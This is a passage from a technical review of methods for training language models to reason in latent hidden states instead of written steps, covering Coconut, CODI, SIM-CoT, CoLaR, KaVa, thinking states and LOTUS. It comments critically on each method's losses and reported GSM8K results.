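The optimizer, AdamW, keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and another, $v$, of their squares, and updates each weight by roughly $m/\sqrt{v}$ times the learning rate. When a stage changes, a latent state replaces text and the loss changes abruptly, but both averages still reflect gradients from the old loss. Chen and colleagues call this "stale momentum". In their plots, gradients spike at every stage change if these averages are reset and stay subdued if they aren't. They interpret the spikes as the model adapting to the new latent position.

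However, a reset not only discards the old direction but also makes the first few updates unusually large, because $v$ has no history to scale them down. Chen and colleagues call the result an "exploration shock". Their comparison doesn't separate the two effects, so stale momentum may be only part of the explanation.

### CODI's teacher and student

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, blame the stages for Coconut's remaining gap to written reasoning. If the model forgets or half-learns something at one stage, the error carries over into the next. Their method therefore has no stages. One model trains in two roles at once:

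1. As the teacher, it receives the question and learns to write out the steps and the answer in the usual way.
2. As the student, it receives the same question, produces six latent states and learns to give the answer.
3. Both roles put the words "The answer is:" before the answer. At the colon, an extra loss pulls the student's hidden state at every layer towards the teacher's.

The total loss is a weighted sum of the teacher's error on its text, the student's error on the answer, and this alignment term:

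$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\lVert \text{sg}(a_l) - b_l \rVert_1$$

Here $a_l$ and $b_l$ are the teacher's and the student's layer-$l$ hidden states at the colon, $M$ is the number of layers, and sg ("stop gradient") means that this term moves the student towards the teacher, not the reverse.

Shen and colleagues chose the colon because it comes right before the answer and can attend to every written step. Using simplified attention without the softmax, they derive that the written steps add a shift to the hidden state the colon would have had without them. The student has no written steps, so its latent states have to produce the same shift.

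In Carmen's problem, the teacher is given 10 × 3 = 30 and 5 × 8 = 40, but not the third step, $S_3$, which is 30 + 40 = 70. $S_3$ therefore plays no part in CODI's training on this problem, though a reader might expect one of the six latent states to hold it. Shen and colleagues delete the last written step from the training data because the teacher could otherwise copy the 70 from it, and the teacher's state at the colon would then contain little else worth imitating. When they kept the last step, accuracy fell from 43.7% to 31.7%.

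CODI's 43.7% with GPT-2 is almost equal to the 44.1% GPT-2 reaches with written steps. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama, CODI reached 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for written steps. In *SIM-CoT*'s reproductions, CODI scored somewhat lower, at 42.0% and 52.7%. CODI needs both the alignment loss and the practice in writing steps. Without the alignment loss, accuracy dropped to 24.5%. The model still wrote good chains of thought in its teacher role, but its latent reasoning didn't benefit. With a separate, fixed teacher, accuracy was 27.1% when the student never practised writing steps and 42.2% when it did.

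Shen and colleagues note that CODI, like answer-only training, gets no gradient until the end of the sequence. They worry most about the first latent state, which is six or more steps from the loss. But in Chen and colleagues' answer-only runs, the first state had the strongest gradient and the later ones faded. This is probably because the answer can attend directly to $L_1$, so the gradient can reach it without passing through the other states. Nobody seems to have measured this for CODI.

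### Neither method assigns steps to states

Neither loss contains a term that compares $L_t$ with $S_t$. The latent states appear only as context, for the text that follows in Coconut's stage-$k$ loss and for the colon and the answer in CODI's. If a model swapped the crossword and sudoku results between $L_1$ and $L_2$, or ignored the latent states, the loss would not change as long as the predictions of the later text (in Coconut) or the state at the colon (in CODI) stayed the same.

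Coconut's training does give a weak signal about order. At stage 1 only $L_1$ exists, so it is the only latent state that could hold the crossword time. But once later stages add $L_2$ and $L_3$, training can rearrange what each state holds. CODI lacks even this signal, because all six states are present from the start, however many steps the solution has. When Shen and colleagues examined what CODI had learned, they found intermediate results separated by seemingly meaningless states, which they suspect are placeholders or transitional stages of a calculation. If so, the model has learned its own layout of roughly two states per result.

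Cui and colleagues therefore classify both methods as weak supervision, and *SIM-CoT* makes the same criticism to motivate its step-level targets. Some of the intended content still emerges without such targets. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a probe recovered the written steps more easily from curriculum-trained states than from states trained on answers alone. This makes sense because predicting the next equation often requires the result of an earlier one.

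### Collapse with more latent states

If the latent states worked like written steps, longer chains should handle harder problems. *SIM-CoT* tested this by training Coconut with more and more latent states on GSM8K-Aug. Accuracy generally improved up to four states, but with a fifth it fell to 12.5%, below the 19.1% of a model that doesn't reason at all.

The paper looked for the cause of the failure by passing each latent state through the language-model head and examining the eight most likely tokens. In a working model, these included both numbers and operators such as + and −, but in the failed model they were nearly all numbers. Latent states like these might still encode 30 and 40 for Carmen's problem, but not whether to add or multiply them.

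The latent states had also become nearly identical. *SIM-CoT* measures this by the average distance between pairs of latent vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$,

$$\text{Dist} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\|z_i - z_j\|_2$$

where $K$ is the number of vectors, and it also measures their average distance from the centre of the vocabulary's embeddings.

| Latent states | Distance between vectors | Distance to vocabulary centre |
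|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.30 | 36.20 |
| 2 | 23.46 | 28.82 |
| 4 | 27.56 | 27.83 |
| 5, normal | 28.34 | 28.34 |
| 5, failed | 4.21 | 39.39 |

The fall from 28.34 to 4.21 fits the loss of operators, because states that are almost the same can't hold different steps. The drift is harder to interpret. The failed model's states are far from the vocabulary, but so are those of the model with one latent state, which didn't collapse. Distance from word representations is therefore not a reliable sign of failure, which also weakens the case that drift caused the answer-only failure.

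*SIM-CoT* attributes the collapse to the lack of step-level supervision. But the table also includes a normal case with five latent states that was trained without that supervision. The lack of a target for each state may make collapse possible, but another factor must determine whether it happens.

Chen and colleagues ran their curriculum for eight stages with no collapse at all. Accuracy rose to 31.2% at stage 6 and was still 29.6% at stage 8. On paper that is well past the point where *SIM-CoT* had trouble. The two set-ups have the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs per stage, but they differ in at least three ways:

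- **Number of vectors.** *SIM-CoT* follows Hao and colleagues in using two vectors per latent state, so its fifth state brings the total to ten. Chen and colleagues use one per step, and their settings list a maximum of six, so the last two stages probably added none.
- **Starting point.** Chen and colleagues begin with a model that has had 11 epochs of written solutions. *SIM-CoT*'s schedule brings in the first latent state after three.
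- **Weight decay.** This setting, which pulls the model's weights towards zero, is 0.1 in *SIM-CoT* and 0.01 in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

The optimizer reset is probably not the explanation, since Chen and colleagues' run without it also completed all eight stages, though with lower accuracy.

The number of vectors seems the most likely cause of the collapse. When Hao and colleagues used three vectors per step instead of two, for a total of nine, accuracy dipped slightly and varied more between runs. The training loss spiked when three vectors were added at once, especially at the last change of stage, so they suggest adding them one at a time. Shen and colleagues also found that accuracy peaked at six vectors for both CODI and Coconut. They think that most problems don't need more and that longer chains are harder to optimise. Both groups varied the number of vectors within a single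 set-up, but neither reported a collapse like the one in *SIM-CoT* or tested the starting point or the weight decay, so the cause remains uncertain.

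## How can a hidden state be trained towards a written step?

Coconut and CODI never compare a latent state with the step it replaces. Two families of methods add that comparison to the training loss. In the first, a decoder generates text from the latent state, and a reconstruction loss measures how much that text differs from the written step. The second, embedding matching, turns the step into a target vector and measures how far the latent state is from it. Cui and colleagues classify both as strong supervision. Chen and colleagues tested them side by side and found that reconstruction helped while embedding matching did harm, though their conclusion about embedding matching is stronger than their evidence supports.

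### Reconstructing the step as text

The main example of a reconstruction loss is *SIM-CoT*. During training it adds a second language model with the same architecture as the first. This decoder receives one latent state, $z_k$ in the paper's notation, and has to write step $k$. It gets neither the question nor the other latent states, so anything specific to the problem has to come through $z_k$. The loss over all $K$ steps is

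$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{n_k}\log p_\phi(y_{k,t} \mid z_k, y_{k,<t})$$

where $y_{k,t}$ is the $t$-th of the step's $n_k$ tokens, $y_{k,<t}$ stands for the correct tokens before it, and $\phi$ for the decoder's weights. The full training objective adds the usual error on the final answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{step}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$$

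The two $\lambda$s set the balance. (The formulas use one vector per step. In the experiments on top of Coconut, each latent state is a pair of vectors.)

For the crossword step in Carmen's problem, 10 × 3 = 30, the decoder starts with only $z_1$ and produces one token at a time. The made-up probabilities below show where the loss comes from.

| Decoder's input | Token to produce | Possible source of the token | Probability | Loss |
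|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 10 | only $z_1$ | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| $z_1$, 10 | × | $z_1$, or a guess among four operators | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| $z_1$, 10 × | 3 | only $z_1$ | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| $z_1$, 10 × 3 | = | the format of the equations | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| $z_1$, 10 × 3 = | 30 | $z_1$, or the decoder's own arithmetic | 0.9 | 0.11 |

The step's loss is 1.71, and about four fifths of it comes from the tokens 10 and 3. The gradient shows how to change $z_1$ to make those tokens more likely, and it continues through $z_1$ into the weights of the model that produced it. It also updates the decoder, so the two models can learn any encoding that works between them. Because $z_2$ depends on $z_1$, a mistake in the sudoku step also sends some gradient back into $z_1$. When training ends, the developers discard the decoder. The model then runs the same latent loop as before, with the same amount of computation.

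The last row of the table shows a weakness. In training, the decoder receives the correct "10 × 3 =", so a decoder that can multiply can produce the 30 itself. $z_1$ can therefore achieve a low loss by encoding which numbers to multiply, even if the model hasn't multiplied them yet. In the third step, the decoder needs to get the 30 and the 40 from $z_3$ to write 30 + 40 = 70, because neither number is in the question. The loss thus forces the model to compute intermediate results, but only by the time a later step uses them.

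The same loss should also discourage the collapse that affected Coconut with five latent states, where the vectors became nearly identical. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ were the same vector, the decoder would have to make the same predictions from both. At best, it would give each equation a probability of one half, so the total loss for the two steps would be at least 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, on every such problem. Consistent with this, the average distance between vectors was 32.81 with five latent states and the reconstruction loss, which is more than even in the normal run without that loss. *SIM-CoT* also reports stable training with up to eight latent states, or 16 vectors.

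### How much SIM-CoT gains

*SIM-CoT* adds the loss to both Coconut and CODI. These are the accuracies on the GSM8K test problems:

| Model | Base method | Base alone | With reconstruction | Gain | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 36.6% | 44.8% | +8.2 | 42.7% |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.0% | 42.6% | +0.6 | 42.7% |
| Llama 1B | Coconut | 33.2% | 42.2% | +9.0 | 58.4% |
| Llama 1B | CODI | 52.7% | 56.1% | +3.4 | 58.4% |
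| Llama 3B | CODI | 60.8% | 62.3% | +1.5 | 71.5% |
| Llama 8B | CODI | 61.1% | 64.1% | +3.0 | 71.7% |

The reconstruction loss improves Coconut by 8 to 9 points but CODI by only 0.6 to 3.4, probably because CODI already gets a rich signal from the written steps through its teacher, while Coconut ends its training on the answer alone. If so, the loss should help most when the base method gets the least signal from the written steps.

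The gains over CODI look even smaller when compared with the higher scores in CODI's own paper (43.7% with GPT-2 and 55.6% with the 1-billion-parameter Llama). The table's results with a reconstruction loss are 1.1 points below those scores with GPT-2 (42.6%) and 0.5 points above them with Llama (56.1%). The comparison within the table is fairer because both runs share a set-up, but much of the 3.4-point gain on Llama might disappear with a better-tuned baseline.

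The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *SIM-CoT* gives the same main gains as the 2025 preprint: 8.2 points over Coconut on GPT-2, 3.0 over CODI on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and 2.1 over written steps on GPT-2. All three match the table, though the abstract leaves out the 0.6 and the 1.5. On the 8-billion model, the method narrows the gap to written reasoning from 10.6 points to 7.6, so most of the gap remains, although the abstract presents the method as closing it on larger models. The preprint's introduction claims a gain of 4.3 points over CODI on GPT-2, which doesn't match the table. The average gain over Coconut on three other test sets is 4.3 points, so the number may have ended up in the wrong sentence.

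With GPT-2, SIM-CoT scores 2.1 points higher than written steps, which would make it the first trained latent method to beat explicit reasoning on this test. The test has 1,319 problems, so the difference is about 28 problems. An accuracy near 43% has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points from the choice of problems alone. Other groups also got slightly higher accuracy from GPT-2 with written steps. Chen and colleagues reached 43.1%, and Shen and colleagues reached 44.1%. It is therefore safer to describe SIM-CoT on GPT-2 as about as good as written steps than as better. SIM-CoT shows no similar advantage with the Llama models.

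Results follow the same pattern on the three other test sets: SVAMP (short problems with varied wording), MultiArith (multi-step problems) and GSM-Hard (the GSM8K problems with larger numbers). For GPT-2, the average rises by 4.3 points over Coconut and by 0.3 over CODI. For the three Llama sizes, the average gain over CODI is between 0.7 and 1.0 points.

A stronger decoder might seem like an easy improvement, but it backfired. *SIM-CoT* paired the 1-billion-parameter Llama with decoders of three sizes:

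| Decoder | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None (CODI alone) | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| 1B | 56.1% | 61.5% |
| 3B | 50.4% | 59.8% |
| 8B | 50.0% | 56.8% |

The model did worse with either of the larger decoders than with no decoder. The paper suggests that the 1-billion-parameter decoder works better because it comes from the same model as the reasoner and so shares its internal representations, whereas a larger decoder may need an extra projection that makes training less stable. A larger decoder may also be able to predict more of each equation without using $z_k$, in which case training would do less to make $z_k$ encode the step. Either way, the loss depends on the decoder as well as on how much of the step a latent state contains, and a mismatched decoder can push the latent states in an unhelpful direction.

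### Matching a vector

Embedding matching needs no decoder. In its simplest form, the target is the average of the embeddings of the step's tokens, and the loss is the squared distance to it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \lVert L_t - \bar{e}_t \rVert_2^2, \qquad \bar{e}_t = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{j=1}^{n_t} E(w_j)$$

Here $w_1, \dots, w_{n_t}$ are the tokens of $S_t$. This takes little compute, and a state that resembles a word's embedding should also be easier for the model to process when the latent loop feeds it back as input.

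The best-known method of this kind is CoLaR ("compressed latent reasoning"). Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think Silently, Think Fast*, cut the written solution into groups of $c$ consecutive tokens, regardless of where steps begin and end, and train the model to predict one vector per group. If each of Carmen's equations takes exactly five tokens, $c = 5$ gives three targets that match the three written steps. With $c = 2$ there are eight targets, for "10 ×", "3 =", "30 5" and so on, and the third contains the end of the crossword step and the beginning of the sudoku step. Training uses a new random $c$ for every update, so that a user can later choose the speed of reasoning by stating $c$ in the prompt.

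Tan and colleagues argue against a plain average. If the embeddings in a group are uncorrelated and each has variance $\sigma^2$, their average has variance $\sigma^2/c$, so the target shrinks towards zero and no longer looks like a typical embedding. They use

$$e_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}\sum_{j=1}^{c} E(w_j)$$

which keeps the variance at $\sigma^2$. For a fixed $c$ this is just the average multiplied by $\sqrt{c}$, so it discards the order of the tokens in the same way. With small groups, though, there is much less order to lose.

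CoLaR also differs from the simple loss in how it predicts the target. The hidden state itself doesn't have to resemble an embedding. A small additional network, the latent head, reads the hidden state and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for the next vector, and the model draws its next input from that distribution. Tan and colleagues first trained the head with a standard likelihood loss, found that it underfitted on simpler arithmetic, and proposed an alternative. For one dimension of the vector, with $\varepsilon$ as standard normal noise, it is

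$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon - e)^2\big] - \alpha\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e_0\,\sigma^2)$$

where $e$ is the target, $e_0$ is the constant 2.718… and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the loss rewards spread. The expectation works out to $(\mu - e)^2 + \sigma^2$. This means that the loss is the ordinary squared distance plus a term that involves only $\sigma$, and that term is smallest at $\sigma^2 = \alpha/2$ however large the model's error is. So the spread doesn't tell anyone how sure the model is. It is in effect a fixed amount of noise, and the rest is plain embedding matching.

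A later phase of reinforcement learning uses the noise to sample several latent chains for the same question. Training strengthens the chains that end in the correct answer, with more weight per state on shorter chains. This phase rewards only the answer, so nothing in it keeps the latent states close to their token-based targets.

CoLaR has a loss on tokens as well as vectors. Given the targets so far, the ordinary language-model head must predict a randomly chosen token from the next group. Over many updates, the head learns to spread its probability over all the tokens in the group. This resembles a crude reconstruction loss that recovers *which* tokens come next but not their order, so CoLaR does not rely on embedding matching alone.

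Tan and colleagues report 14.1% higher accuracy than earlier latent methods at similar compression. Compared with written reasoning, their chains were 53.3% shorter and accuracy was 4.8% lower. On MATH, a harder set that includes algebra and calculus, reinforcement learning improved accuracy by up to 5.4% and shortened the latent chains by 82.8%. The baseline scores probably deserve some caution, because CODI's code was not yet public and its results come from a reimplementation.

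### Matching a teacher's internal states

An embedding depends only on the token, but the hidden state at the same position also reflects the preceding text, which makes it a richer target. Learning from such states goes back to the 2023 paper by Deng and colleagues on implicit chain of thought, in which a student learns from the hidden states of a teacher that works through the written steps.

Cheng and Van Durme (2024), in *Compressed Chain of Thought*, use a teacher's hidden states as targets for a latent loop. They started from an observation about written reasoning: after a model has processed a full chain of thought, an adapter can answer the question from a small subset of the chain's hidden states without losing accuracy. Their method trains a model to generate such a subset directly:

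1. The original model reads the question, the written solution and the answer, and the program stores its hidden states at every layer.
2. A scoring layer, borrowed from earlier work on compressing text, selects a fraction $r$ of the solution's tokens. For a solution of 15 tokens and $r = 0.2$, it would select three.
3. A copy of the model learns to produce the hidden states at those tokens, one after another, without the solution as input.
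4. A further copy learns to write the answer from the question and the generated states.

For the $k$ selected tokens, the loss at layer $l$ is

$$\mathcal{L}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{\sigma^2(z_i^l)}\,\text{MSE}(z_i^l, \hat{z}_i^l)$$

with $z_i^l$ as the teacher's state, $\hat{z}_i^l$ as the generated one and MSE as the mean squared error. Dividing by the variance $\sigma^2$ keeps the loss on a similar scale across layers, whose states differ greatly in size. Cheng and Van Durme train one layer at a time and freeze it before they move on to the next, which they found gave better results.

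These targets don't correspond to written steps in any simple way. The selected tokens are usually punctuation marks and articles. This suits compression, because the hidden state at a full stop can summarise the whole sentence before it. But the scorer could easily select two tokens from one step and none from the next. Cheng and Van Durme point out that grounding the states in text could make it possible to decode the reasoning for inspection, but they present this only as a future possibility.

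*KaVa* (2025) uses the teacher's key-value cache as the training target. For each token, every attention layer stores a key, which determines how much later tokens attend to it, and a value, which is the information they receive. A written chain therefore affects everything after it through this cache. *KaVa* compresses the teacher's cache and trains the latent states to produce similar keys and values. It claims consistently higher accuracy than strong latent baselines, including on solutions written in natural language, where earlier methods often perform poorly.

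*KaVa* calls the compressed cache a "stepwise" signal but acknowledges that compression loses the direct correspondence to tokens. This may not matter for accuracy, but it matters a good deal to an overseer who wants to find the crossword time in $L_1$, because even a perfect match with the compressed cache wouldn't establish which state holds the 30. Richer targets seem harder to tie to a particular step.

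### The two losses under one curriculum

The results so far come from different models, baselines and training schedules. Chen and colleagues added both losses to the same Coconut-style curriculum, using GPT-2 and GSM8K-Aug. Embedding matching used the simple average and squared distance, and reconstruction used a GPT-2 decoder trained alongside the model. Each loss had a weight of 1.0. The table gives the highest accuracy at four of the eight stages and the best overall accuracy they report.

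| Added loss | Vectors per step | Stage 1 | Stage 3 | Stage 6 | Stage 8 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 25.2% | 26.2% | 31.2% | 29.6% | 31.2% |
| Embedding matching | 1 | 20.2% | 22.8% | 23.2% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| Reconstruction | 1 | 35.1% | 30.7% | 33.9% | 34.5% | 34.9% |
| Reconstruction | 2 | 35.0% | 35.6% | 38.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |

(For reconstruction with one vector, the reported best leaves out the slightly higher score from stage 1, when only the first step is latent.)

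Embedding matching lowered the score by 8.0 points compared with no added loss, while reconstruction raised it by 3.7 points with one vector per step. Chen and colleagues credit reconstruction with a 7.9-point gain with two vectors, but their baseline is one vector without reconstruction, so that figure includes any effect of the second vector. They report no run with two vectors and no added loss, and Hao and colleagues got 34.1% from plain Coconut with two. The best estimate of the effect of reconstruction alone in this set-up is therefore 3.7 points.

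That is less than half of the 8.2 points that SIM-CoT gained over Coconut, also with GPT-2. The final scores differ too, at 39.1% and 44.8%, even though both methods combine the curriculum with a reconstruction loss and two vectors per step. The training schedules, starting points and weight decay differ, and any of these might be responsible. Reconstruction helped in both studies, but the results are not a reliable guide to how many points it will add.

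Chen and colleagues also raised the number of latent vectors to its limit, one for every token of the written solution. Accuracy approached that of written reasoning but did not exceed it. They conclude that a method that imitates written steps can do no better than the steps themselves. SIM-CoT's 44.8% is higher than the result for written steps, but the difference is no larger than the noise, so it does not refute this conclusion.

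### What the perfect targets show

Chen and colleagues blame the poor results of embedding matching on both the target and the distance. Their evidence against the target is the oracle test, in which GPT-2 answered from the correct averages and still did slightly worse than with written reasoning. They treat the resulting 41.23% as the ceiling for embedding matching, which trains hidden states towards exactly these averages, and infer that averaging destroys information that reasoning needs.

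It does destroy some. But 41.23% is also higher than every score in the table above, including the 39.1% for reconstruction with two vectors. It is 18 points higher than the 23.2% that embedding matching achieved. If the averages were too poor to reason from, the oracle model would have failed too. Something else must account for most of the loss, either because the model can't hit the targets or because trying to hit them interferes with the rest of its training. (Because the last equation usually contains the answer, the oracle score says little about how well a model can reason from averages, but then it can't show that averages are the problem either.)

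The objection to using squared distance is more promising. Squared distance treats errors in all directions alike. A deviation that turns × into + adds no more to the loss than an equally large one that leaves the step's meaning unchanged, and with 768 dimensions there are many directions in which a small error could change the meaning. A reconstruction loss distinguishes between the two deviations because only the first changes what the decoder writes.

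Squared distance also handles ambiguity badly. Carmen's two products can come in either order, so similar training problems will differ in which comes first. If both orders are equally common, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error lies halfway between the two targets and matches neither equation. A decoder can instead learn to give each equation a probability of one half. Predicting this midpoint could be one reason a model misses its targets even though they contain enough information, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

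The paper's general conclusion is that matching latent states to fixed target vectors is the wrong approach, but its experiments covered only one average over a whole step, one distance, one weight and one small model. It lists model scale among its limitations. It also describes CoLaR and compressed chain of thought as examples of the same approach, but compressed chain of thought doesn't average anything, and CoLaR differs in several ways.

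CoLaR's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that embedding targets necessarily ruin latent reasoning. Its accuracy was only 4.8% below that of written reasoning in a setting that shortened the chains by 53.3%, and it beat other latent methods. Cui and colleagues add that removing its latent states reduced accuracy on GSM8K almost to zero, so its accuracy depended on what embedding matching had put into those states.

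Still, CoLaR doesn't show that the simple loss would work either. Its chains are 53.3% shorter, so each latent state covers about two tokens, whereas Chen and colleagues averaged whole equations of five or more. CoLaR also has a latent head, so the hidden state doesn't have to resemble an embedding, and its token loss gives some of the benefits of reconstruction. Any of these differences could explain why CoLaR works. Adding them one at a time to Chen and colleagues' set-up would show which ones matter. For now, the evidence is against using squared distance to the average of a whole step. It is still unclear how well embedding matching works with smaller groups of tokens or a teacher's hidden states as targets.

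### Reconstruction without the curriculum

Chen and colleagues tested whether a reconstruction loss, which gives every latent state its own training signal, makes the staged curriculum unnecessary. They added both losses to answer-only training, with all six latent states in place from the start.

| Added loss | Answer-only training | With curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 31.2% |
| Embedding matching | 13.1% | 23.2% |
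| Reconstruction | 18.2% | 34.9% |

Reconstruction made no difference, and the model did no better than one without latent states, which scored 18.7%. The gradient was concentrated on the first latent state, as it had been without the decoder.

Their explanation is that the two parts of the loss were minimized separately. Each latent state learns just enough about its step for the decoder to recover it, while the model still gets the answer from the question by a shortcut. For Carmen's problem, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}$ would be low if $L_1$ decoded to 10 × 3 = 30, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$ would be low if the model produced 70, but neither term requires the 70 to depend on $L_1$. Chen and colleagues compare such states to isolated memory banks. Under the curriculum, however, the model must also write the later steps with $L_1$ in place of the first, so training encourages it to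 use $L_1$ while the decoder's supervision gives $L_1$ useful content.

Chen and colleagues' measurements don't quite fit their explanation that reconstruction turned the states into memory banks, though reconstruction could fail that way. If the states had become memory banks, the steps should be easy to recover from them. When Chen and colleagues trained a small transformer to recover the steps from the finished models' states, its average loss was 0.775 with reconstruction and 0.824 without, compared with 0.375 when they combined reconstruction with the curriculum. Reconstruction alone barely made the steps easier to recover, so it seems to have failed at its own task as well as failing to help with the answer. One possible reason is that the two losses conflict, which Chen and colleagues suspect because the gradients were smaller with the decoder than without it.

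They conclude that reconstruction needs the curriculum as a foundation. SIM-CoT's results with CODI suggest that this is a little too strict. CODI has no stages either, but adding reconstruction to it did no harm with GPT-2 and gained 3.4 points with the 1-billion-parameter Llama. Like the curriculum, CODI gives the written steps a second way to influence training, in its case through the teacher's hidden state just before the answer. Reconstruction may need a link of this kind between the latent states and what the model writes next, whether or not it comes from a curriculum.

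## Which hidden state should carry which step?

A step-level loss compares a latent state with a written step, so the designer must first decide which step goes with which state. Carmen's solution has three steps, but many latent reasoners produce six vectors. If each vector counts as a separate latent state, three simple rules for matching states to steps give $L_1$ to $L_6$ quite different targets.

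| Pairing | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_3$ | $L_4$ | $L_5$ | $L_6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 10 × 3 = 30 | 5 × 8 = 40 | 30 + 40 = 70 | no target | no target | no target |
| Equal chunks of text | 10 × 3 | = 30 | 5 × 8 | = 40 | 30 + 40 | = 70 |
| Two states per step | 10 × 3 = 30, with $L_2$ | 10 × 3 = 30, with $L_1$ | 5 × 8 = 40, with $L_4$ | 5 × 8 = 40, with $L_3$ | 30 + 40 = 70, with $L_6$ | 30 + 40 = 70, with $L_5$ |

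If reasoning steps are badly paired with hidden states, the loss still falls, but training pushes the wrong content into those states. For example, if the model tends to work out the sudokus first, a one-to-one loss penalises it for having the correct result, 40, in $L_1$.

Equal chunks look sensible in the table only because Carmen's equations all have five tokens. With four latent states instead of six, $L_2$ would have to carry "30 5 × 8", the end of one step and most of the next. *CoLT* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of pairing for models that reason about images. Its rule gives each latent state an equal number of consecutive tokens, although the paper describes the division as following the logic of the solution. Its decoder loss also shifts the pairing by one place, because it trains each state to produce the text of the *next* chunk. With three states for Carmen's three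 equations, $L_1$ would be assigned the crosswords step but trained to produce 5 × 8 = 40.

One-to-one pairing, which SIM-CoT uses, has the opposite problem: states are left over when a problem has fewer steps than states. In *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran SIM-CoT with GPT-2 on 100 arithmetic problems and compared its six states. The last three had an average cosine similarity of 0.805 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction), compared with 0.591 for the first three. They attribute this to the leftover states having no targets in training, since 99.0% of their training problems have fewer than six steps. This is plausible, but similar states at the end aren't necessarily harmful, since in Carmen's problem, for example, there is nothing left to compute after the third step.

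### Following the order of the question

Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, place each step at the earliest point in the question where it can be inferred. Their model reads the question in chunks of a few tokens and reasons along the way:

1. The language model processes a chunk and passes its hidden states from the second-to-last layer to a "thinking block", a transformer with a single layer.
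2. The thinking block writes out any step that the question now allows, such as 10 × 3 = 30, or only an end marker if there is nothing to work out.
3. A compression block turns this text into a small set of vectors, one for each token of a chunk.
4. The model adds these vectors to its representation of the next chunk just after the first layer, so later reasoning can use the 30 without any extra tokens in the input.

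In Carmen's problem, the crossword step belongs right after "3 crosswords" and the sudoku step right after "8 sudokus". The sum probably belongs after "How much time did she spend?", since the final total comes after the last question in a worked example from the labelling instructions.

The latent vectors come directly from a written thought, so it is clear which step they encode. The written thoughts also speed up training, because the correct ones are available in advance and the model can train on all chunks in parallel. The Coconut loop, by contrast, takes about ten times as much compute at ten latent steps.

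For arithmetic, Amos and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash insert the markers that show where each step goes. They told it to place each marker as early as possible but also to follow the order of the worked solution, and these instructions can conflict. In a problem about sudokus and crosswords, for example, if the solution starts with the sudokus, the marker for the crossword step must come after "8 sudokus", even though the model could have inferred that step sooner. They discarded examples in which Gemini had altered the question or the steps, which left 97.2% of the data, but this check doesn't detect badly placed markers.

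The method therefore assumes that a model can reason in the order the question presents its facts. This suits problems that track a changing quantity. On a coin-flipping task, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained on sequences of up to 10 operations and tested on sequences of 10 to 100. It got 98.4% right with thinking states and 12.4% with written steps.

The question in a word problem often comes only at the end. In one failure, a building has 15 floors of 8 units, and three quarters of the units are occupied. The model calculates 120 units and 90 occupied ones before reaching the question, which is about *unoccupied units per floor*. It answers 30 instead of 2. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 42.2% with thinking states, compared with 32.7% for Coconut and 60.5% for written steps.

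Amos and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating the final question at the start of every problem the model had got wrong. Accuracy rose to 48.7%. Because they retested only the failures, accuracy could not have fallen, and some of the gain may come from giving the model a second attempt with different wording. Even if the whole gain came from seeing the question earlier, the question's position at the end would explain only about a third of the gap to written reasoning.

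The number of states isn't fixed, but several steps can fall into one chunk. The thinking block then writes these steps one after another, without a full run of the language model between them. Accuracy peaked at eight tokens per chunk and declined with larger chunks, which Amos and colleagues attribute to too many steps sharing one update. This is indirect evidence that timing matters. They don't compare early placement with alternatives such as putting every step after the question.

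### One row for every step

Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, avoid the choice between one and two vectors per step by providing far more. Their method, LOTUS, inserts a grid of latent positions between the question and the answer. On Llama models it has six rows, one per written step, and 25 columns, one per token of the step. The model runs over all 150 positions at once and repeats this six times, each time adding the previous hidden states to the input. After the last loop, the ordinary language-model head has to predict the right token from every cell:

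$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\sum_{j=1}^{25}\log p(S_{i,j} \mid h_{i,j})$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the hidden state in row $i$ and column $j$, and $S_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th token of step $i$. The sum covers only the $N$ cells that have a target. For Carmen's problem, 10 × 3 = 30 fills the start of the first row, and the last three rows have no targets.

Unlike SIM-CoT's decoder, the head can't calculate the 30 itself. It receives only one cell, so that cell must already contain the 30. The drawback is that each cell has a separate target. If half of all similar solutions start with the sudokus, the first cell learns to split its probability between 10 and 5, and this loss doesn't stop the row from reading "10 × 8 = 30". To keep the cells consistent, Fan and colleagues rely on the model computing them jointly and on a second loss that trains it to produce the right answer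 from the whole grid.

LOTUS uses the order of steps in the worked solution, but the model doesn't have to compute them in that order because every loop updates all rows. Six rows are enough for 99% of the training problems. For the others, the model writes the steps that don't fit as text.

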